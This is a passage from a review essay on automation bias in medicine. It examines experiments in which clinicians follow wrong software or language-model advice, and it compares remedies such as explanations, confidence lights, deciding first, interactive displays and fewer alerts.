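Less experienced clinicians also have more to gain. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases before and after seeing a language model's ten suggested diagnoses and its reasoning. The less experienced physicians became significantly more accurate, while the specialists did not. When the right diagnosis was missing from the model's list, physicians often failed to improve or did worse. Allowing only senior physicians to use such a tool might prevent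 some errors, but it would also keep the tool from the physicians it helps most.

A clinician's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have judged the advice well. Pathology experts who felt sure of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt sure while using the AI relied on it more. Using the AI also raised average confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. A physician may feel certain after reading a recommendation simply because it agrees with their own view.

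### From experiments to the ward

Experiments include a lot of wrong advice so that researchers have enough of it to study. The advice was wrong in 30% of Goddard's cases, 30% of the main set of mammograms, 38% of the Madrid consultations, and half of the cases that Qazi and colleagues altered for one group. Those proportions affect the results in two ways.

When software makes fewer errors, physicians have fewer chances to follow wrong advice. Suppose that physicians would diagnose 75% of patients correctly on their own, and that wrong advice overturns a third of those correct diagnoses. Among 1,000 patients, the software would cause 75 new errors if its advice were wrong for 300 of them, but only five if it were wrong for 20.

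But physicians may trust reliable software more. Goddard reviewed research on automation outside medicine, which found that people monitored a system less carefully when it was highly but not perfectly reliable. If greater trust doubled the share of right answers that physicians abandoned for wrong advice, the more reliable software would cause ten errors instead of five. That is still far fewer than 75, but each remaining software mistake would be more likely to reach the patient.

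Sepsis alerts are wrong more often than the advice in any of these experiments. In the tests of Epic's second model, between 74% and 89% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The clinicians in the interviews had mostly learned to ignore such alerts, so rates from experiments with mammograms or language models probably overstate how often a false sepsis alert leads to treatment. Fear of blame could still lead a physician to treat a patient who was wrongly flagged.

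Experiments that use written cases could overstate or understate how often clinicians follow wrong advice in practice. A written case puts the evidence against the advice on the same page, so wrong advice could be harder to catch on a ward. But a physician on a ward can also examine the patient, ask a nurse, or wait an hour and repeat a blood test. Participants in an experiment may be less careful because they know no patient will suffer from their mistakes, or more careful because they know someone will check their answers.

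Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That is a fair judgement of the effect's size, but its existence is harder to doubt because it has appeared with electrocardiograms, prescriptions, X-rays and written cases.

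Hospitals could measure how often their own clinicians follow wrong advice, without planting any errors. A hospital could run its sepsis model for a few months without showing anyone the alerts, as in two of the Epic studies, and count how often physicians gave antibiotics to patients with a false alert. It could then show the alerts and repeat the count. Any increase would be a rough estimate of the commission errors that the alerts cause, if little else on the wards had changed.

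## Whether checking catches the errors

A physician who follows wrong advice may not have checked it, or may have checked it and missed the error. Requiring more checks helps only if physicians who look at the right information usually notice what is wrong. Few experiments have recorded whether participants looked at that information, and the most useful one involved medical students and drug alerts.

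### A drug reference one click away

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case had a short history and a list of drugs, one of which the students were supposed to leave out because it was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangerous prescriptions as potentially lethal and five as serious.

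In a third of the cases, the software gave a correct alert about the dangerous drug. In another third, it gave no alert about that drug and a false alert about a safe one. The researchers switched the alerts off for the remaining cases and told the students so. Students could open a standard drug reference with one click throughout, including from the alert itself. The researchers warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them against the reference.

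Without alerts, students prescribed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8%, while faulty ones raised it to 78%. When a false alert warned against a safe drug, students left the drug out 64% of the time, compared with 7% without alerts.

The system logged which reference pages the students opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used these logs to compare students who opened the page with the information needed to decide correctly with those who did not. They excluded cases in which they had deliberately interrupted the student.

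| Drug and alert | Opened the relevant page | Error rate if opened | Error rate if not opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug, alerts switched off | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous drug, correct alert | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Dangerous drug, software missed it | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe drug, false alert | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

The identical error rates in the last two rows are a coincidence. Students opened the page about the missed drug in 37 of 240 cases and the page about the falsely flagged drug in 111 of 227.

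Those two rows describe the same set of cases, so the false alert seems to have drawn students' attention to the wrong drug. They looked up the safe drug in about half of cases and the dangerous one in less than a sixth. With the alerts off, they had looked up the dangerous one in nearly half. A physician who checks every alert could make the same mistake. After a sepsis alert about the woman with the new hip, her physician might examine her wound and chest thoroughly but never look at her calf, which is swollen from a blood clot.

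Opening the page was associated with far fewer errors, but the researchers did not randomly assign students to open it. Thirty-four students opened at least one page in every case and 11 never opened any, so careful students may have both read more and known more. A student who already suspected a drug also had more reason to look it up. Lyell and colleagues reasonably think it very likely that reading less caused some of the errors, but the table probably overstates how many.

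Even if reading explained the whole difference, a rule that made every student open the page would have reduced the rate at which they followed false alerts only from 65% to 46%. That is still about six times the rate at which students without alerts left out a safe drug. Checking lowers the error rate, but people can still make the error after opening the right page.

Checking also prevents more errors when more of the alerts are false. Opening the page made almost no difference when the alert was correct, but it reduced mistaken responses by 37 percentage points when the alert was false. If 70 of every 100 alerts were false, opening the page each time would prevent up to 26 mistaken responses. If only five were false, it would prevent about two, for the same amount of reading. This supports the critics of full review when software is very accurate, but not when most of its alerts are false,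 as with sepsis.

### Looking without seeing

Lyell and colleagues use the term "looking-but-not-seeing" for errors people make even with the necessary information in front of them. They suggest that people who rely on automation put less mental effort into what they read, and the reading times offer some support for this. In cases where students opened at least one page, they spent an estimated 34% of their time on the reference with the alerts off, 26.6% with faulty alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. With faulty alerts, students who resisted the false alert spent 29.7% of their time reading, compared with 23.6% for those who followed it.

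But even with the alerts off, 35% of the students who opened the right page still prescribed the dangerous drug. The rate was higher with faulty alerts, at 46%, but that was only 17 errors in 37 cases, and chance could easily explain the gap. Much of the failure may therefore come from the ordinary difficulty of applying drug information to a particular patient. For example, a student might read that a drug is unsafe in kidney failure but not connect this to a blood result in the patient's history.

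Reading less also explains only part of the harm from faulty alerts. Suppose that students with faulty alerts had opened the page about the dangerous drug as often as they did with the alerts off, but had otherwise made errors at the rates in the third row. They would have prescribed the drug in this share of cases:

(0.471 × 45.9%) + (0.529 × 82.8%) ≈ 65%

The actual error rate was 77% with faulty alerts and 47% with the alerts off. More reading would have removed about 12 points of that 30-point increase. Most of the rest came from students who did not open the page in either situation. With the alerts off, they recognised the danger 42.5% of the time, presumably from memory. With faulty alerts, they recognised it only 17% of the time, so they seem to have stopped using what they already knew.

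Students who read the page and still obeyed a false alert may have been unsure whether the alert was wrong, because the page did not say so directly. They had to notice that it did not list the supposed danger, and it is hard to be sure that something is missing from a text. The researchers had told them to deal with any error by leaving the drug out, so an unsure student may have thought that this was the cautious choice. Keeping the drug also meant giving a reason for overriding the alert. Some of the 46% may therefore reflect caution rather than trust in the software. A physician who reads the record, finds nothing that rules out sepsis and signs the antibiotic order is in much the same position.

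Students also overrode 8% of the correct alerts, often because the patient regularly took the drug or needed treatment for the condition. Neither reason makes a dangerous drug safe. This mistake was much less common than the opposite error.

### Low effort and overload

Faulty alerts misled the students most of the time, even though they had one patient at a time and no time limit. These conditions differ from the overload that people often blame for automation bias, and from the multitasking that *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links to complacency.

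The researchers also tried to make the work harder. Simple cases had three drugs and three other facts that might matter, such as an allergy or a test result, while complex ones had eight drugs and nine such facts. In some simple cases, the software interrupted students as they read the reference and made them calculate a dose before continuing. Neither change affected how often faulty alerts misled the students.

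In a companion analysis of the same experiment, Lyell and colleagues measured the students' cognitive load. As expected, students found the complex cases more demanding. But those who missed a dangerous drug had a lower cognitive load than those who caught it. Cognitive load did not differ between students who obeyed a false alert and those who didn't.

The students who missed the drugs had a lower load, probably because they were not checking. If overload had caused the errors, their load should have been higher. Entering eight prescriptions and waiting for an alert takes much less effort than comparing each drug with the patient's history. Psychologists use the term "cognitive miser" for a person who prefers a quick and adequate way of thinking to a slower, more accurate one. If this explanation is right, physicians can show automation bias even when they are not tired or overburdened.

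This is good evidence that people can show automation bias without being overloaded, but it doesn't show that overload is harmless. Students missed almost as many dangerous drugs in simple cases as in complex ones even with the alerts off (46% and 48%), so the complex cases may not have been hard enough to make a difference. Alternatively, the researchers suggest, both kinds of case may already have been demanding enough to produce the bias.

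The complex cases do seem to have made the checks more superficial. The median simple case took two minutes and 45 seconds, and students who used the reference spent about 34% of their time on it. The median complex case took five minutes and 25 seconds, but the share fell to about 20%. That is roughly 55 seconds of reading for three drugs and 63 seconds for eight:

55 ÷ 3 ≈ 18 seconds per drug
63 ÷ 8 ≈ 8 seconds per drug

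These figures are rough because the median times include cases in which students opened no page. But they suggest that students were willing to read for about a minute, however much there was to check. A ward physician with 15 patients may be willing to read for less time.

### Advice that is hard to verify

Some advice takes much more work to verify than other advice, and this may matter more than how busy the physician is. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, in which people could check the automation and could do the task without it. They rated how hard each task was to verify. They found automation bias even when people were doing a single task, although most researchers had thought it appeared only when people were doing several things at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis and were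 hard to verify.

They concluded that the bias was associated with cognitive load and that designers might reduce the bias by reducing the load. That seems to conflict with the companion analysis, in which students with a lower load missed more errors. Both can be true if people avoid difficult checks. A check's difficulty is the work needed to do it properly, while cognitive load depends on the work a person actually does. Someone who expects a check to be difficult may skip it, and so have a low load and miss the error.

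Neither study tested this explanation directly. The studies in the review also reported automation bias in very different ways, and few tested whether errors were significantly more common with automation than without it. The link with difficulty is therefore plausible but has not been measured.

The students' check was easy by hospital standards. The answer was on one page, which a pharmacist had confirmed was clear and sufficient, and everything relevant about the patient was in a short history. But the physician treating the woman with the new hip can't look up whether she has sepsis, and has to weigh her wound, her steroid and the trend in her pulse. Blood culture results may not be available until the next day or later.

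Qualified physicians know more than students, though, and would recognise many dangerous prescriptions without looking anything up. The error rates in this experiment are therefore a poor guide to how often a ward physician's check would fail.

### Sixty patients and a wrong label

Physicians could also check software against what happens to their patients. If a score keeps predicting outcomes that do not occur, an attentive physician should eventually stop believing it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they worked as doctors.

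Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it.

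At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). The researchers took the correct answer to be how much the drug changed the chance of recovery.

| Drug and AI label | Share of patients treated | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
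| Working drug, less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

After 60 patients, physicians still thought the drug worked better in the group that the AI had favoured. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, and neither that rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how they used the drug.

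The evidence in the first experiment was less clear than it might appear, because the physicians' own decisions affected it. They gave the drug to fewer of the patients labelled less sensitive, so fewer of those patients recovered:

highly sensitive: (0.89 × 70%) + (0.11 × 20%) ≈ 65% recovered
less sensitive: (0.56 × 70%) + (0.44 × 20%) ≈ 48% recovered

Physicians who only noticed which group was doing better would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, they had to compare the treated patients in the two groups. The wrong label also did harm. About five fewer patients out of every 30 recovered in the less sensitive group than in the other.

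Physicians had no such excuse in the second experiment, because 70% of patients in every group recovered with or without treatment. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70 in both experiments, which suggests that many physicians reported how often treated patients recovered without considering how often untreated ones did. That mistake has little to do with AI. No group saw the patients without labels, so physicians might have overrated the useless drug anyway. The effect of the AI is the gap of about 20 points between the ratings for the two labels.

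Vinas and colleagues did not tell the physicians whether anyone had tested the AI, and they think most of the physicians probably assumed that someone had. The physicians also had no patient histories or examination findings. The results are better evidence of how people learn from outcomes than of how often a wrong classification would go uncorrected on a ward.

Outcomes on a ward may be even harder to learn from. Suppose the sepsis alert about the woman with the new hip is false, and her physician gives her an antibiotic. Her temperature returns to normal two days later, as it would have without treatment. The physician may remember the alert as helpful and trust the next one more.

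### Errors left in discharge summaries

Physicians who check AI-written text find some kinds of error much more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a children's emergency department. Clinicians prepared discharge documents for 59 children from the usual templates, and a language model drafted documents for another 58 for them to check.

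The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were not just signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). A difference that large would rarely occur by chance. In total, they caught 24 of the 44 errors, slightly more than half.

An unsupported statement is probably easier to notice than a wrongly expanded abbreviation, because it conflicts with what the clinician remembers about the child. The wrong expansion appears where the reader expects a medical term and may look plausible. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. To find the error, the clinician has to go back to the original note and think about what its writer meant.

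The trial's raters judged none of the errors left in the physicians' final records to be serious, but 58 drafts are too few to rule out serious errors. If one summary in 20 contained a serious error, a sample of 58 would still include none about 5% of the time.

A second reader can find errors that the first one left. At NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, residents edited a smaller share of AI-generated discharge summaries, but the senior physicians who then reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. The residents' lighter editing therefore does not show that the drafts were better.

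Editing can also remove things that were right. In a South Korean study reported by the urgent care journal JUCM, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes by hand and also edited a language model's drafts. Reviewers scored the unedited drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, the edited notes 4.23, and the handwritten notes 4.03. The drop after editing is small, and a physician may have had good reason to cut a detail. But the number of changes a physician makes is a poor measure of whether the check worked. A hospital would learn more by comparing a sample of signed summaries with the original records and counting the errors that remain.

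## Whether a shorter check can catch as much

Medical students who opened the right page of a drug reference still followed a false alert nearly half the time, so more reading alone would leave many errors in place. A shorter check might catch as many errors as a full review if it directed the physician to the evidence most likely to show that the advice is wrong. Designers have tried to do this by having the software explain its advice, display a confidence level, withhold its advice until the physician has made a judgement, or make the record easier to search. Hospitals can also send fewer alerts, which leaves more time for each one.

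### Explaining the advice

An explanation shortens a check only if verifying it takes less work than making the decision without it. Suppose the sepsis alert for the woman with the new hip lists a possible wound infection and cites a nurse's 1 p.m. record of redness. Her physician can read the nurse's note and lift the dressing in two minutes, whereas looking for every possible source of infection might take 20. If the wound is clean, the physician can see that the explanation was wrong.

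Now suppose the explanation is that the patient's pulse contributed 31% of the score and her white-cell count 24%. The physician can confirm both readings in seconds but still doesn't know whether she has an infection, and so has to assess her from scratch as well as read the explanation.

Some statements are also much easier to verify than others. The physician can confirm that she takes prednisolone with one look at the medication list. But if the software reports that nothing in her history weakens her immune system, the physician can confirm that only by doing a full review of her history.

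*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing three formats of GPT-4 output. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz, with one or two scans and about 55 words of text per case. One group worked without AI. The second group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

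Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 19.2 points. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Seeing only a diagnosis improved accuracy by 5.0 points and seeing a ranked list improved it by 2.5, but chance could explain either gain.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses give this little support. The ranges below include cases where the explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

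| Format | Model's diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists rejected GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with a step-by-step argument as with no argument. The argument seems to have helped mainly by leading them to accept more of the right ones. GPT-4 also got one more case right out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to five points of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point advantage. The group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but its advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

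The ranked list gave the worst results, although seeing alternatives should prompt people to consider them. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming some options discourages people from thinking of others, but that can't explain why radiologists didn't choose a correct diagnosis that was on the list. The cases GPT-4 got wrong varied by format, so its errors in the list format may also have been harder to spot.

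The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words and the bare diagnoses 63. At 240 words a minute, an explanation takes about half a minute more to read. It was more than three times as long as the case it explained, so a radiologist could have reread the whole case in less time than it took to read the explanation. A hospital record may run to hundreds of pages, so an explanation that points to the right page could save far more time on a ward. It could also do more harm there, because a physician who hasn't read the rest of the record can't see what the explanation leaves out.

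Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in health care and other fields and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Both very technical and very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. The coloured X-ray maps that failed to protect clinicians from biased predictions fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

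Romeo and Conti want explanations that prompt people to check the advice independently. A sepsis alert designed that way might show the best evidence against sepsis beside the evidence for it. For the man with leukaemia, it could show seven years of high white-cell counts next to today's count.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

Software can also flag the recommendations that most need checking, without explaining them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical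 tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a trial register, three language models from different companies each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 60%, 70% and 75% would produce a red light, and ratings of 90%, 95% and 100% an orange one.

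Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. If all of the improvement was on the three cases with faulty recommendations, the physicians scored about 15 points higher on those cases. The same group's earlier trial used an older version of ChatGPT, and faulty recommendations in half the cases lowered the average score by 14 points. The signals may have undone around half the harm, although the two trials involved different physicians and different models.

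This is good evidence that physicians respond to a warning, but much weaker evidence that the warning would appear when they needed it. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations themselves, and language models may detect such errors more easily than those a language model would make. If a misleading case leads ChatGPT to the wrong diagnosis, it may mislead the other models too, and they would then rate that diagnosis highly. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the same model that generated the recommendations.

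The trial also combined two signals, the accuracy figure and the lights, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Every session lasted about 75 minutes, so the result reflects how good decisions were in a fixed time and does not show how much time a physician might save.

In an invented example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and such a light turns red for 70 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. Spending ten minutes reviewing each recommendation would take 167 hours, while reviewing only the 160 red ones would take 27. If a review catches half of the errors it covers, reviewing everything catches 50 errors and reviewing the red ones catches 35. The shorter check would also catch 50 only if physicians with fewer cases to review became more careful and caught 71% of the 70 errors marked red.

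For sepsis alerts, the lights would be more useful than the accuracy figure. A notice that only 20% of alerts are correct might stop a physician from giving an unneeded antibiotic, but it might equally lead the physician to dismiss a correct alert.

### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

A physician who records a judgement before seeing the advice can't have copied it. The physician may move on if the two agree, and has a reason to look again if they don't. The drawback is that the physician has to do the task once without help.

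In an early test, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022, *Who Goes First?*) asked 19 practicing veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's results and could revise their answers.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own decision before seeing it. Nearly all the difference came from non-urgent findings. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully anyway.

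Deciding first helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. On findings that experts rarely dispute, it raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Taken at face value, those figures mean that deciding first improves overall accuracy only when:

4 × share of advice that is wrong > 2 × share that is right

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer works better overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The AI in this study was wrong about 6% of the time, so seeing its answer immediately was slightly better overall. Most sepsis alerts are false, which would favour deciding first. But the differences in this study are small enough that they could be due to chance, and a result from dog X-rays may not apply to a hospital ward.

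Radiologists spent an average of 191 seconds per image when they decided before seeing the AI's results and 189 seconds when they saw the results immediately. Their speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that radiologists who saw the results immediately may have spent longer considering them.

People who decided before seeing the AI's answer rarely changed their minds afterwards. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and about 5% of those where the AI disagreed with them. They also found the AI less useful. If people almost never change their minds after a disagreement, a second opinion does little to catch their errors.

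Physicians responded more to a second opinion that discussed their reasoning. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse a case itself, compare its analysis with the physician's, and criticise both. Physicians had an hour to complete up to six written cases, which were taken from real patients and included each patient's history, examination and laboratory results.

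| Who answered | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician with usual references | 75% | – |
| Physician first, then GPT-4's opinion | 82% | 688 seconds |
| GPT-4's opinion first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% | – |

Chance could explain the differences in score and time between the two orders, and the trial had too few cases to detect a three-point gap reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw GPT-4's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Six physicians, all in the group that answered first, did not follow the instructions in every case. Without them, that group averaged 723 seconds, a minute and a half longer than the other group, and this difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

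After physicians who answered first saw GPT-4's opinion, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of these physicians never asked GPT-4 a question, yet all 14 changed at least one answer. The veterinary radiologists had seen only a percentage and a flag for each finding, so GPT-4's written criticism may explain the difference, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

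GPT-4's opinion was also less independent than it appeared. The researchers had told it to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers, but it received both at the same time. In a sample of 29 cases, it listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matching cases where it had not seen a physician's answers, it listed all three of those diagnoses only 3% of the time. A physician could easily mistake such agreement for independent confirmation. Designers could avoid this by withholding the physician's answers until the model has finished its analysis.

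Nobody planted errors in GPT-4's advice, so this trial can't show which order catches more of them. Because GPT-4 was usually right, seeing its advice early should help. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which physicians became more accurate if they saw diagnostic suggestions before forming a first idea, but suggestions seen afterwards hardly helped.

An alert makes it harder for a physician to decide before getting the software's advice, because the alert itself reveals that the software has flagged a possible problem. A hospital could still hide part of the advice. The alert about the woman with the new hip might prompt her physician to assess her for infection, and show the score and the antibiotic order only after the physician had entered an opinion. Even if this step added a minute and a half, it would take much less time than a ten-minute review.

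### Making the record easier to check

Much of the time in a full review is spent finding information. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AICare, software designed to reduce this searching. It plots a patient's predicted risk over months of visits and lists the measurements that most influenced the prediction. Clicking on a measurement, such as albumin, shows its history on the same chart. A language model adds a short written summary.

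Sixteen clinicians in China, including nurses and medical students, each assessed ten real patients. Those in nephrology estimated a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year, and those in obstetrics estimated the risk of premature birth. Each used AICare for five patients and a fixed display of the same data for the other five.

The clinicians rated their workload lower with AICare and felt more confident, but they did not work noticeably faster. The 12 whose screens the researchers could analyse averaged 118 seconds per patient with it and 113 without it. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for only eight clinicians, whose average rose from 62.5% to 72.5% with AICare. Each clinician saw five patients in each condition, so the total rose from 25 correct answers out of 40 to 29, which could easily be chance.

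Experience may affect how people use such a display. Senior clinicians took longer with AICare (132 seconds against 114) and inspected more individual values, and their correct answers rose from 14 to 20 out of 25. Junior clinicians worked faster (75 seconds against 111) and inspected less, and their correct answers fell from 11 to nine out of 15. That decline is only two answers, and there were only three juniors in each comparison. Still, a display that makes the work feel easier could lead the least experienced clinicians to check less, and this would be harder to notice because they also feel more confident.

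AICare used laboratory values and other structured data but not clinicians' notes, so it would miss an operation recorded only in an old discharge summary. A language model can read those notes and write a summary in which every statement links to its source passage. Reading a 40,000-word record at 240 words a minute would take nearly three hours. If the summary made 20 statements, spending ten seconds on each link would take just over three minutes, and following only the three most important links would take 30 seconds.

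Some physicians already check AI answers in a similar way. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, describes physicians who look up the references a model gives and judge whether the sources are reliable. One used the AI search engine Perplexity because it lists its sources. Even a reliable source may not support the model's statement, so the physician also has to read the cited passage.

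Links help a physician catch invented or distorted statements, but they can't reveal what a summary leaves out. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, studied summaries but didn't test links. Their company, Careology, makes an app in which cancer patients record symptoms, medicines and vital signs. Nineteen people, including cancer clinicians at a London hospital, rated summaries of these entries after comparing them with the patients' data.

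The reviewers gave mostly high ratings, but they noticed missing, ambiguous and outdated information. One reviewer expected medication details that the model had never received. Some summaries didn't make clear what period the data covered. The reviewers could find these problems because they had gone through the data themselves, but a summary is meant to save readers that work.

A second AI system may not substitute well for that work. Ahmad and colleagues had another language model score 103 summaries, and it rated some as very incomplete. People who inspected those summaries found that the main fault was the absence of the patient's name after the first sentence.

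Factual errors also remain common when clinicians work with language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined earlier studies and found that documentation improved but factual error rates were still about 26–36%. In the three studies that measured time, working with a model took 0.4 minutes longer on average, with a plausible range from about four minutes less to five minutes more.

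Making the summary answer the same questions for every patient with a sepsis alert could reduce omissions. The questions could cover earlier infections, cancer, steroids and a missing spleen, which is close to what clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania asked for. For each item, the summary would either link to the evidence or state that the model had found none and list the documents it had searched. The physician would still have to trust every "none found", but would know that the model had searched.

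### Sending fewer alerts

A hospital can also save checking time by removing alerts that rarely help, and clinicians may then pay more attention to the rest. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from monitoring devices. Thirty reported mostly negative effects, such as extra work and interruptions, and 14 reported positive ones. Several linked frequent false alerts to slower or fewer responses from staff.

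*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 76% of physicians found prescription alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the number and 55% admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them. The researchers then tested the effect of removing two types of alert, one for "powerful drugs" and one for "multiple prescriptions". Physicians received about 13,000 fewer alerts a month, and their prescribing did not change significantly from its earlier trend.

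If each alert had taken 4.8 seconds, the average from the large US health system described earlier, removing them saved about 17 hours a month:

13,000 × 4.8 seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 17 hours

This is good evidence that the alerts had little effect on ordinary prescribing, but it can't rule out harm to a few patients. If one alert in 13,000 had prevented a serious mistake, removing the alerts would lead to one such mistake a month, too few to notice in the prescribing totals. The test also doesn't show whether physicians checked the remaining alerts more carefully.

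Hospitals may keep alerts that clinicians nearly always dismiss, because the administrators who could remove them judge alerts by different standards. Khan and Schnipper found that administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety incident. Clinicians wanted alerts to change treatment and improve patients' health.

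Some alerts need to be repaired rather than removed. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) set out to find and correct faulty alerts across a health system while keeping the alerts that improve care. A hospital might keep the first sepsis alert for a patient but stop repeats once a physician has started treatment, much as Duke stopped requiring nurses to call in those cases.

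### Leaving some cases to the software

Physicians would have more time for difficult cases if AI decided the cases it was confident about, as in the economists' proposal for chest X-rays described earlier. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher in medical AI, would also show clinicians the AI's opinion on the remaining scans, but only when the clinicians were unsure.

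If the AI alone decides every case it is confident about, an unsure radiologist will get its opinion only on cases where it is less confident, and in those cases its predictions tended to make radiologists less accurate. To avoid this, the system would need two thresholds. For instance, the AI might decide alone when it was at least 98% sure, offer advice between 85% and 98%, and give no advice below 85%.

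Even then, the approach would help little with sepsis alerts that have a positive predictive value of 20%, because very few of them would reach the upper threshold. Software could more plausibly take over narrow tasks involved in checking an alert, such as collecting the patient's old blood counts.

### Ranking the options

The table ranks the options by how well experiments support them as a way to catch errors with less checking.

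| Option | Effect on errors | Effect on time | What clinicians worked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confidence signals (Qazi and colleagues) | Scores 7.6 points higher when half of the advice was faulty | Same session length for everyone | Written cases |
| 2. Deciding first (Fogliato and colleagues; Everett and colleagues) | Possibly fewer errors when advice is wrong, more when it is right | From no difference to about 90 seconds more | X-rays of dogs; written cases |
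| 3. Step-by-step explanations (Spitzer and colleagues) | Better accuracy overall, but no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses | About 30 seconds more reading | Short cases with scans |
| 4. Interactive display (Zhu and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change, but lower workload | Real records over many visits, without notes |
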